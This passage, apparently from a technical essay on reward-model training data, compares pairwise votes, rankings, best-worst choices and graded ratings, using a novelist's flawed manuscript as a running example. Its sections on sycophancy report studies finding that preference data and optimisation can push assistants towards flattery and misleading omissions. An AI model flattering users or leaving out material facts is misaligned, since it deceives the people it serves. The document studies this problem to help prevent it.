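A developer who allows ties can count each one as half a win for each response, as Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos do. In the loss, a tie then pulls the gap between the two responses' values towards zero. In their simulation, two items of equal value tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the difference in value grows. Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties, though they suggest that ties could be used as evidence that the difference is small. Without a tie option, a rater with no preference still has to choose, and may do so based on length or layout.

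Ties are ambiguous in disclosure data. A rater who ties C with D may think both treat the novelist well, or she may have skimmed past the one clause in C that mentions the plot. In the second case, the tie is evidence that the novelist might miss the clause too.

A near-even vote is ambiguous in a more serious way. Here are two invented groups of 100 raters comparing B with D.

| | Indifferent raters | Two camps |
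|---|---|---|
| Who they are | All 100 choose as if tossing a coin | 50 choose B 95% of the time, and 50 choose D 95% of the time |
| Expected votes for B | 50 | 50 |
| Reward gap | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 | ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| Chance that a rater takes the same side in a second, similar scenario | 50% | 90.5% |

The reward model learns from both groups that B and D are equally good. That is true for the indifferent raters, but everyone in the divided group prefers one of the two, so either answer will disappoint half of them. The last row shows how to tell the groups apart. A rater in either camp takes her usual side twice with probability 0.95² and the other side twice with probability 0.05², so her two votes agree with probability 0.905. The developer therefore needs each rater to judge several similar scenarios, and a record of who cast which vote. Collecting one vote each from thousands of people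 would give a more precise estimate of the difference in reward, which is zero, but wouldn't show whether the raters were indifferent or divided.

Adding a compromise response, C, that is everyone's second choice doesn't reveal the camps either. The B camp votes for C over D, the D camp votes for C over B, and C ties with both. All three responses get the same reward, although C is the only one that neither camp ranks last. If the camps split 60 to 40 instead of evenly, B wins 59 per cent of the votes and the reward gap is 0.36, the same as if every rater mildly preferred B.

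### Speed as a sign of strength

Another way to learn how strongly a rater prefers one response is to time her choice. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but reading speed and response length also affect how long they take. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one rater. Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds to choose B over F and 2.3 seconds to choose B over C. Their method trains the reward model to give B a bigger lead over F than over C, without assuming how much the reward gap should change for each second of difference. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

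In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61 to 83 per cent of the data. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to general requests. The researchers suspect that the recorded times included other work, because the raters also had to explain and categorise their choices. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear helped little. Using the agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points.

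Neither response time nor agreement between raters is a safe measure of preference strength on disclosure without checking. A rater may take a long time to choose between B and D because she cares strongly about both honesty and the novelist's nerves, but her slowness would count as indifference. Similarly, a split vote would count as a weak preference, which is wrong if the raters form two camps with strong opposing views.

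### Whether comparisons reward comfort over truth

Critics often say that comparisons teach models to flatter, because people like to hear that they are right. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which Mrinank Sharma and others found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the responses were.

The most detailed test of the charge is a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which examined three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own messages. The third was Community Alignment, the five-country dataset with four responses to each request. The researchers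 kept only the 41,783 conversations in which the user made some claim, and split each four-way choice into pairs.

A language model then rated how agreeable each response was on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, with omitting a concern in between. It also labelled whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't a fault. The figures below are the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

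| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

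Raters leaned slightly towards validating responses, often where the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the lean was strongest when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. Stakes had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the overall figure rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Even these figures probably overstate the problem for disclosure, because the scale combines tone with content. It ranks a soft challenge as more agreeable than a strong one, so a vote for B over A adds to the total even though both responses tell the novelist about the plot. The researchers also counted how often a response wrongly agreed with the user, which is closer to leaving out a material fact. On that measure, the lean was only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were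 also less likely to challenge users who were right.

The labels are uncertain. The grader matched the majority view of three human judges on about 92 per cent of 299 test items. But when two other language models did the same grading, kappa between pairs of models was only 0.39 to 0.52 on whether agreement was inappropriate. All three models found a positive overall lean in every dataset.

The datasets differ in many ways besides the number of responses compared, so the study cannot show that choosing between two responses causes flattery or that choosing among four prevents it.

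- **Raters.** Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own messages, while Community Alignment asked its raters for their own opinions.
- **Requests.** Moral or interpersonal claims appear in 30 per cent of the Community Alignment conversations and 13 per cent of those from HH-RLHF.
- **Responses.** Community Alignment varied its responses by cultural values, so they often agreed with the user to the same degree. Seventy per cent of its pairs tied on agreeability, compared with 40 per cent in HH-RLHF, and every tie pulls the figure towards zero.

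Excluding tied pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. The remaining difference could be due to the raters' role or to the number of options. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own messages will favour agreement more, because they share any mistaken belief the message expresses. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with that conjecture but does not test it. If they are right, novelists recruited to judge responses to their own drafts would bring this bias as well as first-hand experience.

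Research on personal advice also suggests that raters reward tone more than they reward going along with a mistake. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. Preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 1,445 requests.

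| Share of responses that… | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's feelings | 38% | 33% |
| Use indirect language | 58% | 54% |
| Accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% |

The last difference was not statistically significant. The pattern was the same in another 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. "Indirect" means suggesting instead of instructing, as in "you might want to try", so an indirect response can still state the fault in full. D lets the novelist go on thinking that her book is ready, which is closer to accepting a mistaken premise, and raters showed no preference for that. But the labels don't record whether a response left out something the user needed to know, so the study cannot rule out a preference for omission.

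### From a small lean to a trained model

A small bias in the votes can still have a large effect after training. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which the user held a wrong belief, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the responses with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

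Their analysis also shows why an average can mislead. Suppose D and E each beat A, B and C in 60 per cent of votes, while F, the outright lie, wins only 5 per cent against each of the same three. If A, B and C have a reward of 0, then D and E have 0.41 and F has −2.94. The three responses that leave out the fault average −0.71, so the data seem to favour disclosure. Suppose also that the assistant initially gives each of the six responses equally often. In the standard formula, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

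| Training pressure β | Answers that leave out the fault |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 2 | 60% |

Gentle training mostly removes F, so omissions become rarer. Stronger training favours D and E, the highest-scoring answers. A developer who saw raters reject white lies by a wide margin could still end up with an assistant that misleads people with true statements.

Researchers now disagree about whether comparisons are the main source of the problem in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. Just before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on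 average.

This evidence counts against blaming comparisons for most of the flattery in those models, but it doesn't show that the comparisons were sound. Some scores were already too high to rise much. One model agreed with users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time both before and after preference training. If the preference data had clearly favoured unwelcome truths, the scores should have dropped sharply, but none fell by more than six points. The paper also covers only the preference data that these three developers used.

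Ratings can also favour comforting responses. In the studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), participants discussed policy questions with an assistant or asked it for feedback on their emails, without comparing two responses side by side. They rated the version instructed to put accuracy first lower for respect and satisfaction than the other versions, although it was the least likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

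### Counting omissions

General datasets don't show how raters treat a missing fact, so a developer should measure this in her own data. Someone who knows the material fact but hasn't seen the votes marks whether the novelist would learn it from each response. The developer then counts how often raters chose a response that wouldn't have told the novelist the fact.

The count of how often raters prefer omission should include only mixed pairs, in which one response states the fact and the other leaves it out. Suppose a dataset has 1,500 comparisons. Both responses state the fact in 300 of them, neither does in another 300, and the remaining 900 are mixed. If raters choose the omission in 506 of the mixed pairs, that is 56 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points if the votes are independent. Counting all 1,500 would give 54 per cent, but that figure includes 300 pairs in which the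 rater could not choose disclosure.

The next step is to split the mixed pairs by tone. These numbers are invented too.

| Mixed pairs | Number | Omission chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses equally warm | 400 | 168 (42%) |
| Omission warmer | 400 | 328 (82%) |
| Omission brisker | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 900 | 506 (56%) |

The first row shows that when the tone is equal, raters prefer responses that tell the novelist. Omissions still win in the total because the dataset pairs warm omissions with brisk disclosures four times as often as it pairs brisk omissions with warm disclosures. More votes on the same pairs would only confirm the 56 per cent, so the developer should add disclosures as warm as B and collect votes on those.

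Finally, the developer should test the trained reward model on equally warm pairs from scenarios outside its training data. If the model scores the omission higher in well over 42 per cent of them, it has learned from the unbalanced pairs to favour omission more than the raters intended.

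## Ranking several responses, or choosing from a set

A rater who compares B with D and then B with F has to read B twice. A developer can avoid some of that rereading by showing several responses to the novelist together. With four responses, which make six pairs, there are three common tasks:

- In a full ranking, the rater puts all four in order, which settles all six pairs.
- In a best-worst choice, she names only the best and the worst, which settles five.
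- In a single choice, she picks her favourite, which settles three, because it shows only that the favourite beats each of the others.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The usual model of rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks her favourite from the whole set, then her favourite from what remains, and so on until one response is left. At each step, the probability of picking a response is *e* raised to the power of its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity for every response still available.

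Suppose B has a reward of 1, C has 0.5 and D has 0. The chance of the order B, C, D is then:

P(B first) = e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 2.72 / 5.37 ≈ 0.51

P(C next) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0) = 1.65 / 2.65 ≈ 0.62

P(B, C, D) ≈ 0.51 × 0.62 ≈ 0.32

The other five orders share the remaining 68 per cent.

| Order | Chance |
|---|---|
| B, C, D | 32% |
| C, B, D | 22% |
| B, D, C | 19% |
| D, B, C | 12% |
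| C, D, B | 8% |
| D, C, B | 7% |

So even the most likely order occurs less than a third of the time, and one rater's ranking is weak evidence about the rewards. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The training loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the rater's ranking, so the loss for the order B, C, D is 1.15.

Each step divides by the scores of the other responses, so a whole ranking has to be in the same training batch. Kaufmann and colleagues, who use the model to order comparisons by strength, sometimes split long rankings to fit them in a batch. They can also split a ranking so that no part contains a tie.

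The model assumes that adding a response to the set doesn't change the relative odds of the others, which is wrong when two responses are nearly the same. Suppose half of all raters prefer B and half prefer D, and the developer adds a reworded copy of D. The model predicts that each response will win a third of the time, but B's supporters will probably stay with B while D's supporters split between the two versions, giving 50, 25 and 25 per cent. When fitted to those single choices, the model scores B higher than D by ln(50/25), or 0.69, although the two would tie in a direct comparison. The error could just as easily favour omission, if a set held three similar disclosures and only one response like D. A developer should therefore remove near-duplicates before showing a set.

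### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Many developers skip the Plackett–Luce formula and convert each ranking into pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. With nine responses, each one appears in eight pairs, so a single pass can train on it eight times.

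OpenAI's solution was to process all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses. Lambert explains that averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

The pairs remain dependent after averaging. If a rater puts B above C and C above D, she has also put B above D, so the third pair adds no information. Treating the three pairs as separate votes, with the rewards above, gives that ranking a probability of 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.73, or 0.28, instead of 0.32. It also gives a total probability of 21 per cent to circular results, such as B beating C, C beating D and D beating B, which no ranking can produce.

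Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared splitting rankings into pairs with using each ranking whole. They proved that both methods approach the true rewards as the data grow, provided that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With enough data, using the whole ranking gives more precise estimates. Splitting is still a reasonable shortcut for training, but it can badly mislead a developer who counts each pair as a separate vote. If 100 raters each rank all six responses, they produce 900 mixed pairs, which would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if they were independent votes. But if every rater applies one rule throughout, such as always putting candour first, the data contain only 100 independent opinions and the margin is about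 10 points.

Even the full Plackett–Luce formula assumes that people's judgements are more independent than they are likely to be. It treats a rater's verdict on B against D as having no bearing on her verdict on A against F. Theorists can use this assumption to get several independent comparisons from one ranking, but *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that the benefit may be an artefact of the model. Its example is a set made of several copies of two items, where a real person is unlikely to judge the same pair afresh each time. For disclosure data, it is safer to calculate uncertainty by rater, for example by repeatedly resampling whole raters instead of single pairs.

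### The noisy middle

Most raters can probably pick the responses to the novelist that they like best and least. C, D and E are likely to fall in between, where some evidence suggests people are least consistent. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had 101 people rank ten life values, such as security and benevolence, twice within minutes. The value in first place changed in 54 per cent of cases, the one in last place in 62 per cent and the one in sixth place in 81 per cent. The rate rose steadily from both ends towards the middle.

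This is partly because an item in the middle can move up or down, while an item at the end can move only one way. But the middle values also seem to have been closer together. Another group both ranked the values and made best-worst choices. On a scale from −1 to 1, their best-worst scores differed by 0.40 between the top two values and 0.38 between the bottom two, but by only 0.11 on average between neighbouring values elsewhere in the order. *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, a randomised trial in which one group of panellists rated items and another ranked them, also found that the groups' priorities diverged more often on items of moderate importance.

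The top of a ranking can also be unstable. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, had GPT-4 rank seven models' answers to each of 2,714 prompts, five times over. Only 8.4 per cent of the top answers came top every time, while 20.2 per cent of the bottom answers came bottom every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports a similar pattern in people who scored answers from 1 to 5, with most agreement about the worst answers and least about the best. When several responses are good, raters may agree only on which ones are bad. That could happen with the novelist if a set contained three responses as careful as B.

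Devine used the instability to filter his data. In five of six languages, a model trained on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings did at least as well as one trained on all of them. The same filter would be risky for disclosure because it would remove scenarios where raters waver between C and D, which show how much kindness a rater will give up to have the fault mentioned. The remaining data would be cleaner but would mostly cover easy choices, such as B against A.

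### Choosing only the best and the worst

In best-worst choice, raters make only the judgements that people find easiest. If a rater sees B, C, D and F and picks B as best and F as worst, the developer knows that B beats the other three and that C and D both beat F. The developer doesn't learn how C compares with D, which is unfortunate here because C mentions the missing plot and D doesn't.

The developer can fill the gap by asking one more question about the two middle responses, which completes the ranking. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, points out that sets of three avoid the problem, since naming the best and worst gives the full order. The developer can also vary the sets. Suppose a rater's true order, from best to worst, is B, C, D, E, A, F. Six different sets of four contain both C and D. In the three that include B, she picks B as best and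 something other than C or D as worst, so the order of C and D stays unknown. In the three without B, she picks C as best, which shows that she prefers it to D.

Analysts usually score each response by subtracting the share of showings in which it was chosen as worst from the share in which it was chosen as best. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near zero can mean that raters rarely chose the response as either best or worst, or that many chose it as best and about as many chose it as worst. Here are invented choices by 100 raters who all saw the same four responses.

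| Response | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, careful, with a next step | 60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| C, strengths, then the fault | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D, strengths only | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| F, "it's ready" | 0 | 60 | −0.60 |

C and D have the same score, but three-quarters of the raters chose D as either best or worst, while hardly anyone chose C as either. Pairwise votes would show such a split only if the developer tracked raters across similar scenarios. The separate counts of best and worst show it directly, so a developer should keep them as well as the score.

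The best-known evidence that this format is reliable comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), which used both methods to collect judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. For the rating scale, twenty crowdworkers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst choice, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set. Each method used just over 64,000 annotations.

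Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the scale. Best-worst choice reached 0.95 with about 30 per cent of the annotations the scale needed. The difference was much larger for phrases containing a negation or a modal verb such as "might" or "should".

| Terms | Best-worst choice | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
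| Phrases with a modal verb | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Scores within a small group of similar phrases lie close together, which lowers the correlation for any method, so the 0.17 partly reflects how the researchers divided the terms. But both methods scored the same phrases, and the correlation was far higher for best-worst choice. This is encouraging for research on disclosure, because tactful answers are full of negations and modals. A rater may find it easier to say whether "it might not be quite ready" is harsher than "agents will stop reading there" than to give it a number.

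Equal numbers of annotations don't mean equal work in this comparison, because a best-worst annotation requires two decisions about four terms, while a rating requires one decision about one term. The result may also not hold for paragraphs, since comparing four paragraphs is harder than comparing four short phrases. High reliability doesn't make the judgements valid.

Best-worst choice also gave more consistent results than ranking or rating in studies of other tasks. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agreement between people's first and second attempts averaged 0.69 for best-worst choice and 0.47 for ranking, on a measure where 1 means an identical order. Some of that advantage probably comes from asking people for more judgements, since the best-worst task had eleven rounds and took nearly twice as long. In one experiment in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*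 (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019), 389 people judged how attractive 30 faces were. Their best-worst scores were better than their ratings at predicting how they later ranked sets of three faces. That test may have favoured best-worst choice because it resembles ranking, so a second experiment had people judge how distinctive the faces were in two sessions several days apart. Best-worst scores were again more consistent than ratings.

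If the scores will be used to train a reward model, it also matters how well a model can learn from them. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) used several formats to have GPT-3.5 judge the strength of emotions in tweets, then trained a smaller model on the scores from each format. On new tweets, the smaller model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.735 when it was trained on best-worst choices, 0.655 when trained on single ratings, and 0.783 when trained on human judgements.

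But those human scores came from best-worst choices. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 on news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. When the prompts followed the original set-up closely, its ratings matched the human scores better than its best-worst choices did (0.73 against 0.69). People had rated most headlines near the bottom of the scale, and best-worst choices can't reproduce that because they force the scores apart. They would also spread out the scores of four responses that all hid the missing plot in the same way.

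### Inferring a trade-off from single choices

The simplest way to use a set is to ask raters for one favourite, as Community Alignment did with four responses at a time. Agreement can look low because a larger set gives raters more ways to disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves picked the same text out of four about 60 per cent of the time. Chance would give 25 per cent, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.47. InstructGPT's raters agreed on 72.6 per cent of pairwise comparisons, but chance would give 50 per cent, so kappa is about 0.45.

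Single choices can also show how people weigh honesty against kindness, if the options differ in known ways. The clearest example is *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020). In one of its scenarios, Bob has given a poem recital and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it went. Zero to three hearts show what she really thought. Ann wants to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both.

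Each of the 202 participants in the United States read twelve scenarios, one for each combination of the four ratings and three goals. They put together Ann's answer by choosing "It was" or "It wasn't" from one menu and "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing" from another, so there were eight possible utterances.

As with the one-star cake, people leaned towards indirect answers, such as "It wasn't terrible", when the poem was bad and Ann had both goals. They used more negations then than when she wanted only to inform or only to be kind. To explain the pattern, the researchers gave each utterance a utility with three parts:

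Utility = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation − cost of extra words

- Information is the logarithm of the probability that Bob, having heard the answer, would give to Ann's true opinion.
- Kindness is the number of hearts that Bob would expect his poem to deserve, on average, after hearing the answer.
- Self-presentation is the logarithm of the probability that Bob would see in Ann the particular mix of honesty and kindness that she wants to show.

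The three weights add up to 1. The probability of choosing an utterance is proportional to *e* raised to a multiple of its utility, the same rule that Plackett and Luce's model uses for a first choice. The researchers then estimated the weights that best explained people's choices.

An example shows why two parts are not enough. Suppose the poem deserves no hearts, the weights are 0.54 for information and 0.46 for kindness, and the answers have these invented effects on Bob.

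| Answer | Bob's probability for no hearts | Information | Kindness (hearts) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 90% | −0.11 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 5% | −3.00 | 1.5 | −0.93 |
| "It was amazing" | 1% | −4.61 | 2.8 | −1.20 |

If Ann doesn't care how she comes across, the blunt answer is easily better than "It wasn't terrible", which tells Bob little, flatters him only moderately and is a word longer. "It wasn't terrible" becomes attractive once she does care. If she says "terrible", Bob will conclude that she doesn't mind hurting him, and if she says "amazing", he may suspect that she is only being nice. "It wasn't terrible" suggests that she cares about both his feelings and being honest, even though it neither comforts nor informs him very well. The full model was the only version tested that reproduced people's strong preference for such answers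 about the worst poems. The data favoured it over the next best version by a factor of at least 50,000.

Adding the third part also changed the estimated weight on kindness.

| Ann's goal | Kindness, two-part model | Kindness, three-part model | Self-presentation, three-part model |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| To be kind | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

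Adding self-presentation to the model lowers the weight on kindness from 0.46 to 0.11, although the choices are the same. The two-part model already explained 92 per cent of the variation in people's choices, against 97 per cent for the full one, so a developer who tried only the simpler model would have had little reason to doubt the 0.46. The full model counts much of the apparent kindness as self-presentation, where the mix that Ann projects is 36 per cent information and 64 per cent kindness. Two developers could therefore build rewards from the same answers, with one giving kindness four times as much weight as the other.

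In this model, kindness concerns how Bob feels about his poem, and self-presentation concerns how he sees Ann. An assistant's reward model trained on choices that mix the two may favour answers that sound considerate but leave the novelist unsure whether her plot works.

The weights also reflect participants' predictions of what a speaker would say, rather than their judgements of what she should say. The question was what Ann would "be most likely to say" given her goal. Participants might have thought that she should be franker, or that Bob would want her to be. To get a target for training, a developer would have to ask what Ann should say and fit the model again.

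Two simplifications further limit the comparison with the novelist. Ann can only give a verdict, so she can't name a fault and suggest a remedy as B does. Kindness also covers only how good Bob believes his poem is now. The researchers suggest that a version that included later effects might explain why being informative is often kind. The novelist is a good example, since the truth could spare her a round of rejections.

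### The same model applied to language models

Murthy and colleagues fitted the three-part model to language models' choices among the same eight phrases. They tested 2024 and 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no step-by-step reasoning, a little, or a moderate amount. With no goal specified, a little reasoning shifted the mix that models projected by 0.23 towards information, on a scale from 0 to 1. A moderate amount had about the same effect.

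The more useful result for disclosure came from prompting language models to make someone feel good. The researchers had predicted that sycophancy would show up as a high weight on self-presentation, low weights on information and actual kindness, and a projected mix that leaned towards kindness. All three model families showed this pattern. A two-part model could not have separated wanting to seem kind from being kind. However, the language models were following an instruction to please, and the researchers have not yet tested for the pattern in models trained to be sycophantic.

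They also tracked the weights during preference training, using two open models, two training methods and two feedback datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is synthetic and stresses truthfulness and following instructions. Training on it increased the weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF generally increased the weight on kindness. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and differences between the two starting models persisted whichever feedback they received.

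The feedback might matter more than this suggests. One of the two training methods used a reward model that had already been trained on parts of both datasets, which would make their effects harder to tell apart. A developer could still use the method by fitting the weights to an assistant's choices before and after training on disclosure data. The change in weights would be easier to trust than either set alone, as long as it was in the same direction in both the two-part and the three-part model.

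## Rating each response on a scale

The main argument for graded ratings is that a rater who scores each response separately can mark all of them as unacceptable. If the only candidate responses to the novelist were D, E and F, a comparison, a ranking or a best-worst choice would still produce a winner, and training would push the assistant towards it, even though none of the three tells her about the plot. Graded ratings also let a developer ask about several qualities of the same response. For six responses, a rater gives only six scores, while a full set of comparisons takes fifteen votes.

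Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected both ratings and comparisons from fifteen experts in Chinese painting. The experts, in three panels of five, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. The ratings took about 7 hours of expert time in total and the comparisons about 108. The comparisons ordered the paintings more consistently than the ratings did, but they could not show how good any painting was. The researchers set the level of their final scores using the paintings whose ratings the experts most agreed on.

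### Scoring disclosure, impression and care separately

If the points on a 1-to-5 scale have no descriptions, each rater has to decide what a 3 means, so a developer should describe them. Here is a draft scale for the novel scenario, written for raters who know about the missing plot.

| Score | Disclosure of the material fact | Impression she is left with | Care for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denies the fault or never mentions it | The book is certainly ready | Curt or harsh |
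| 2 | Hints that something may be wrong | The book is probably ready | Civil but cold |
| 3 | Mentions a vaguer fault, such as slow pacing | No clear idea either way | Polite and neutral |
| 4 | States the fault where she could miss it | Not ready, but she misjudges the work needed | Considerate |
| 5 | States the fault where she will notice it | Promising, but the middle needs a plot first | Warm throughout |

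The impression score in the second column shows differences that the disclosure score doesn't. D and F both get 1 for disclosure, but F tells her outright that the book is ready, while D only lets her assume it. A gets 5 for disclosure but 4 for impression, because a reader might conclude that the whole book is hopeless. Raters should skip the disclosure score when a scenario has no bad news.

These are my own scores, with two ways of combining them.

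| Response | Disclosure | Impression | Care | Equal weights | Half the weight on care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blunt | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.75 |
| B, careful, with a next step | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 | 4.50 |
| C, strengths, then the fault | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D, strengths only | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| E, hedges | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 2.75 |
| F, "it's ready" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

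As in the earlier example with candour and kindness, the order depends on the weights. A ranks above D when the weights are equal, but D ranks above A once care has more than about 43 per cent of the weight. When care has half the weight, F also ranks above A.

Now suppose the developer asks for a single overall score in whole numbers. One rater weighs the three qualities equally, and another gives care half the weight. They disagree about whether A or D is better, but after rounding, both give each response a 3. The developer sees four identical scores for an honest, unkind answer and a kind, incomplete one.

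With separate scores, the developer can change the weights later without going back to the raters. She can also require a disclosure score of at least 4 before care counts, so that kindness can't make up for a missing fact. Only A, B and C would pass, and B and C would then rank well ahead of A because of their care scores.

Zhao and colleagues had experts score five qualities for a similar reason. If one expert's overall score mainly reflects technique and another's mainly reflects mood, they seem to disagree about a painting when they actually disagree about how much each quality should count. Even with separate questions, a rater charmed by D may give it a higher impression score than it deserves. One safeguard is to have different people score disclosure and care.

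### Training on the scores

With comparisons, the reward model learns from the gap between two responses. With ratings, it can learn from one response at a time, using the regression loss. If a rater gives response *y* to message *x* a score of *s*, the loss is:

Loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If the rater gives B a 4 and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 2.25. A prediction of 3.5 reduces it to 0.25. When several people have rated the same response, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean of their scores. If raters score three qualities, the model can have one output for each, and training minimizes the sum of their losses. The developer combines the outputs into one reward after training.

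Adding 10 to every reward makes no difference to the Bradley–Terry loss, but here it would make every prediction badly wrong. The reward therefore keeps the meaning of the scale, and a predicted 1 for disclosure is a bad result whatever the other responses were like. (The section on budgets covers a matched test of reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons.)

The loss also treats all steps on the scale as equal. On the disclosure scale, the novelist first learns what is wrong with her book at 4, so the step from 3 to 4 may matter more to her than the step from 4 to 5. The developer can correct for that by giving the points unequal values, such as 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, before training.

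Averaging hides divided opinion, as it does with pairwise votes. The model learns to predict 3 for D's overall quality whether all ten raters give it a 3 or five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The lowest possible average loss is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the developer can still see a difference in the ratings, even if each person rated only one response. But a wide spread doesn't prove that there are two camps, because some raters are stricter than others about everything.

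### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose a strict rater would give B a 3 and D a 1, and a lenient rater would give B a 5 and D a 4. Both prefer B. But if the strict rater scores only B and the lenient rater scores only D, D gets the higher score, 4 to 3. A comparison avoids this problem because a rater's strictness affects both responses equally.

The differences can be large even among experts. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in only 10 per cent of answers, and another did so in 81 per cent. Each panel rated different paintings, which could explain part of the range, although every panel's set included good, middling and poor ones. The experts had studied reference paintings for each level of the scale and could look at them again while they worked. Such examples may well reduce differences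 in strictness, but large differences clearly remained in this study.

The researchers then compared each expert's ordering of the paintings with the consensus. The correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings and from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons. Comparisons still matched the consensus more closely when the researchers gave both formats the same number of judgements. The two ranges overlap, so the choice of expert mattered as well as the format.

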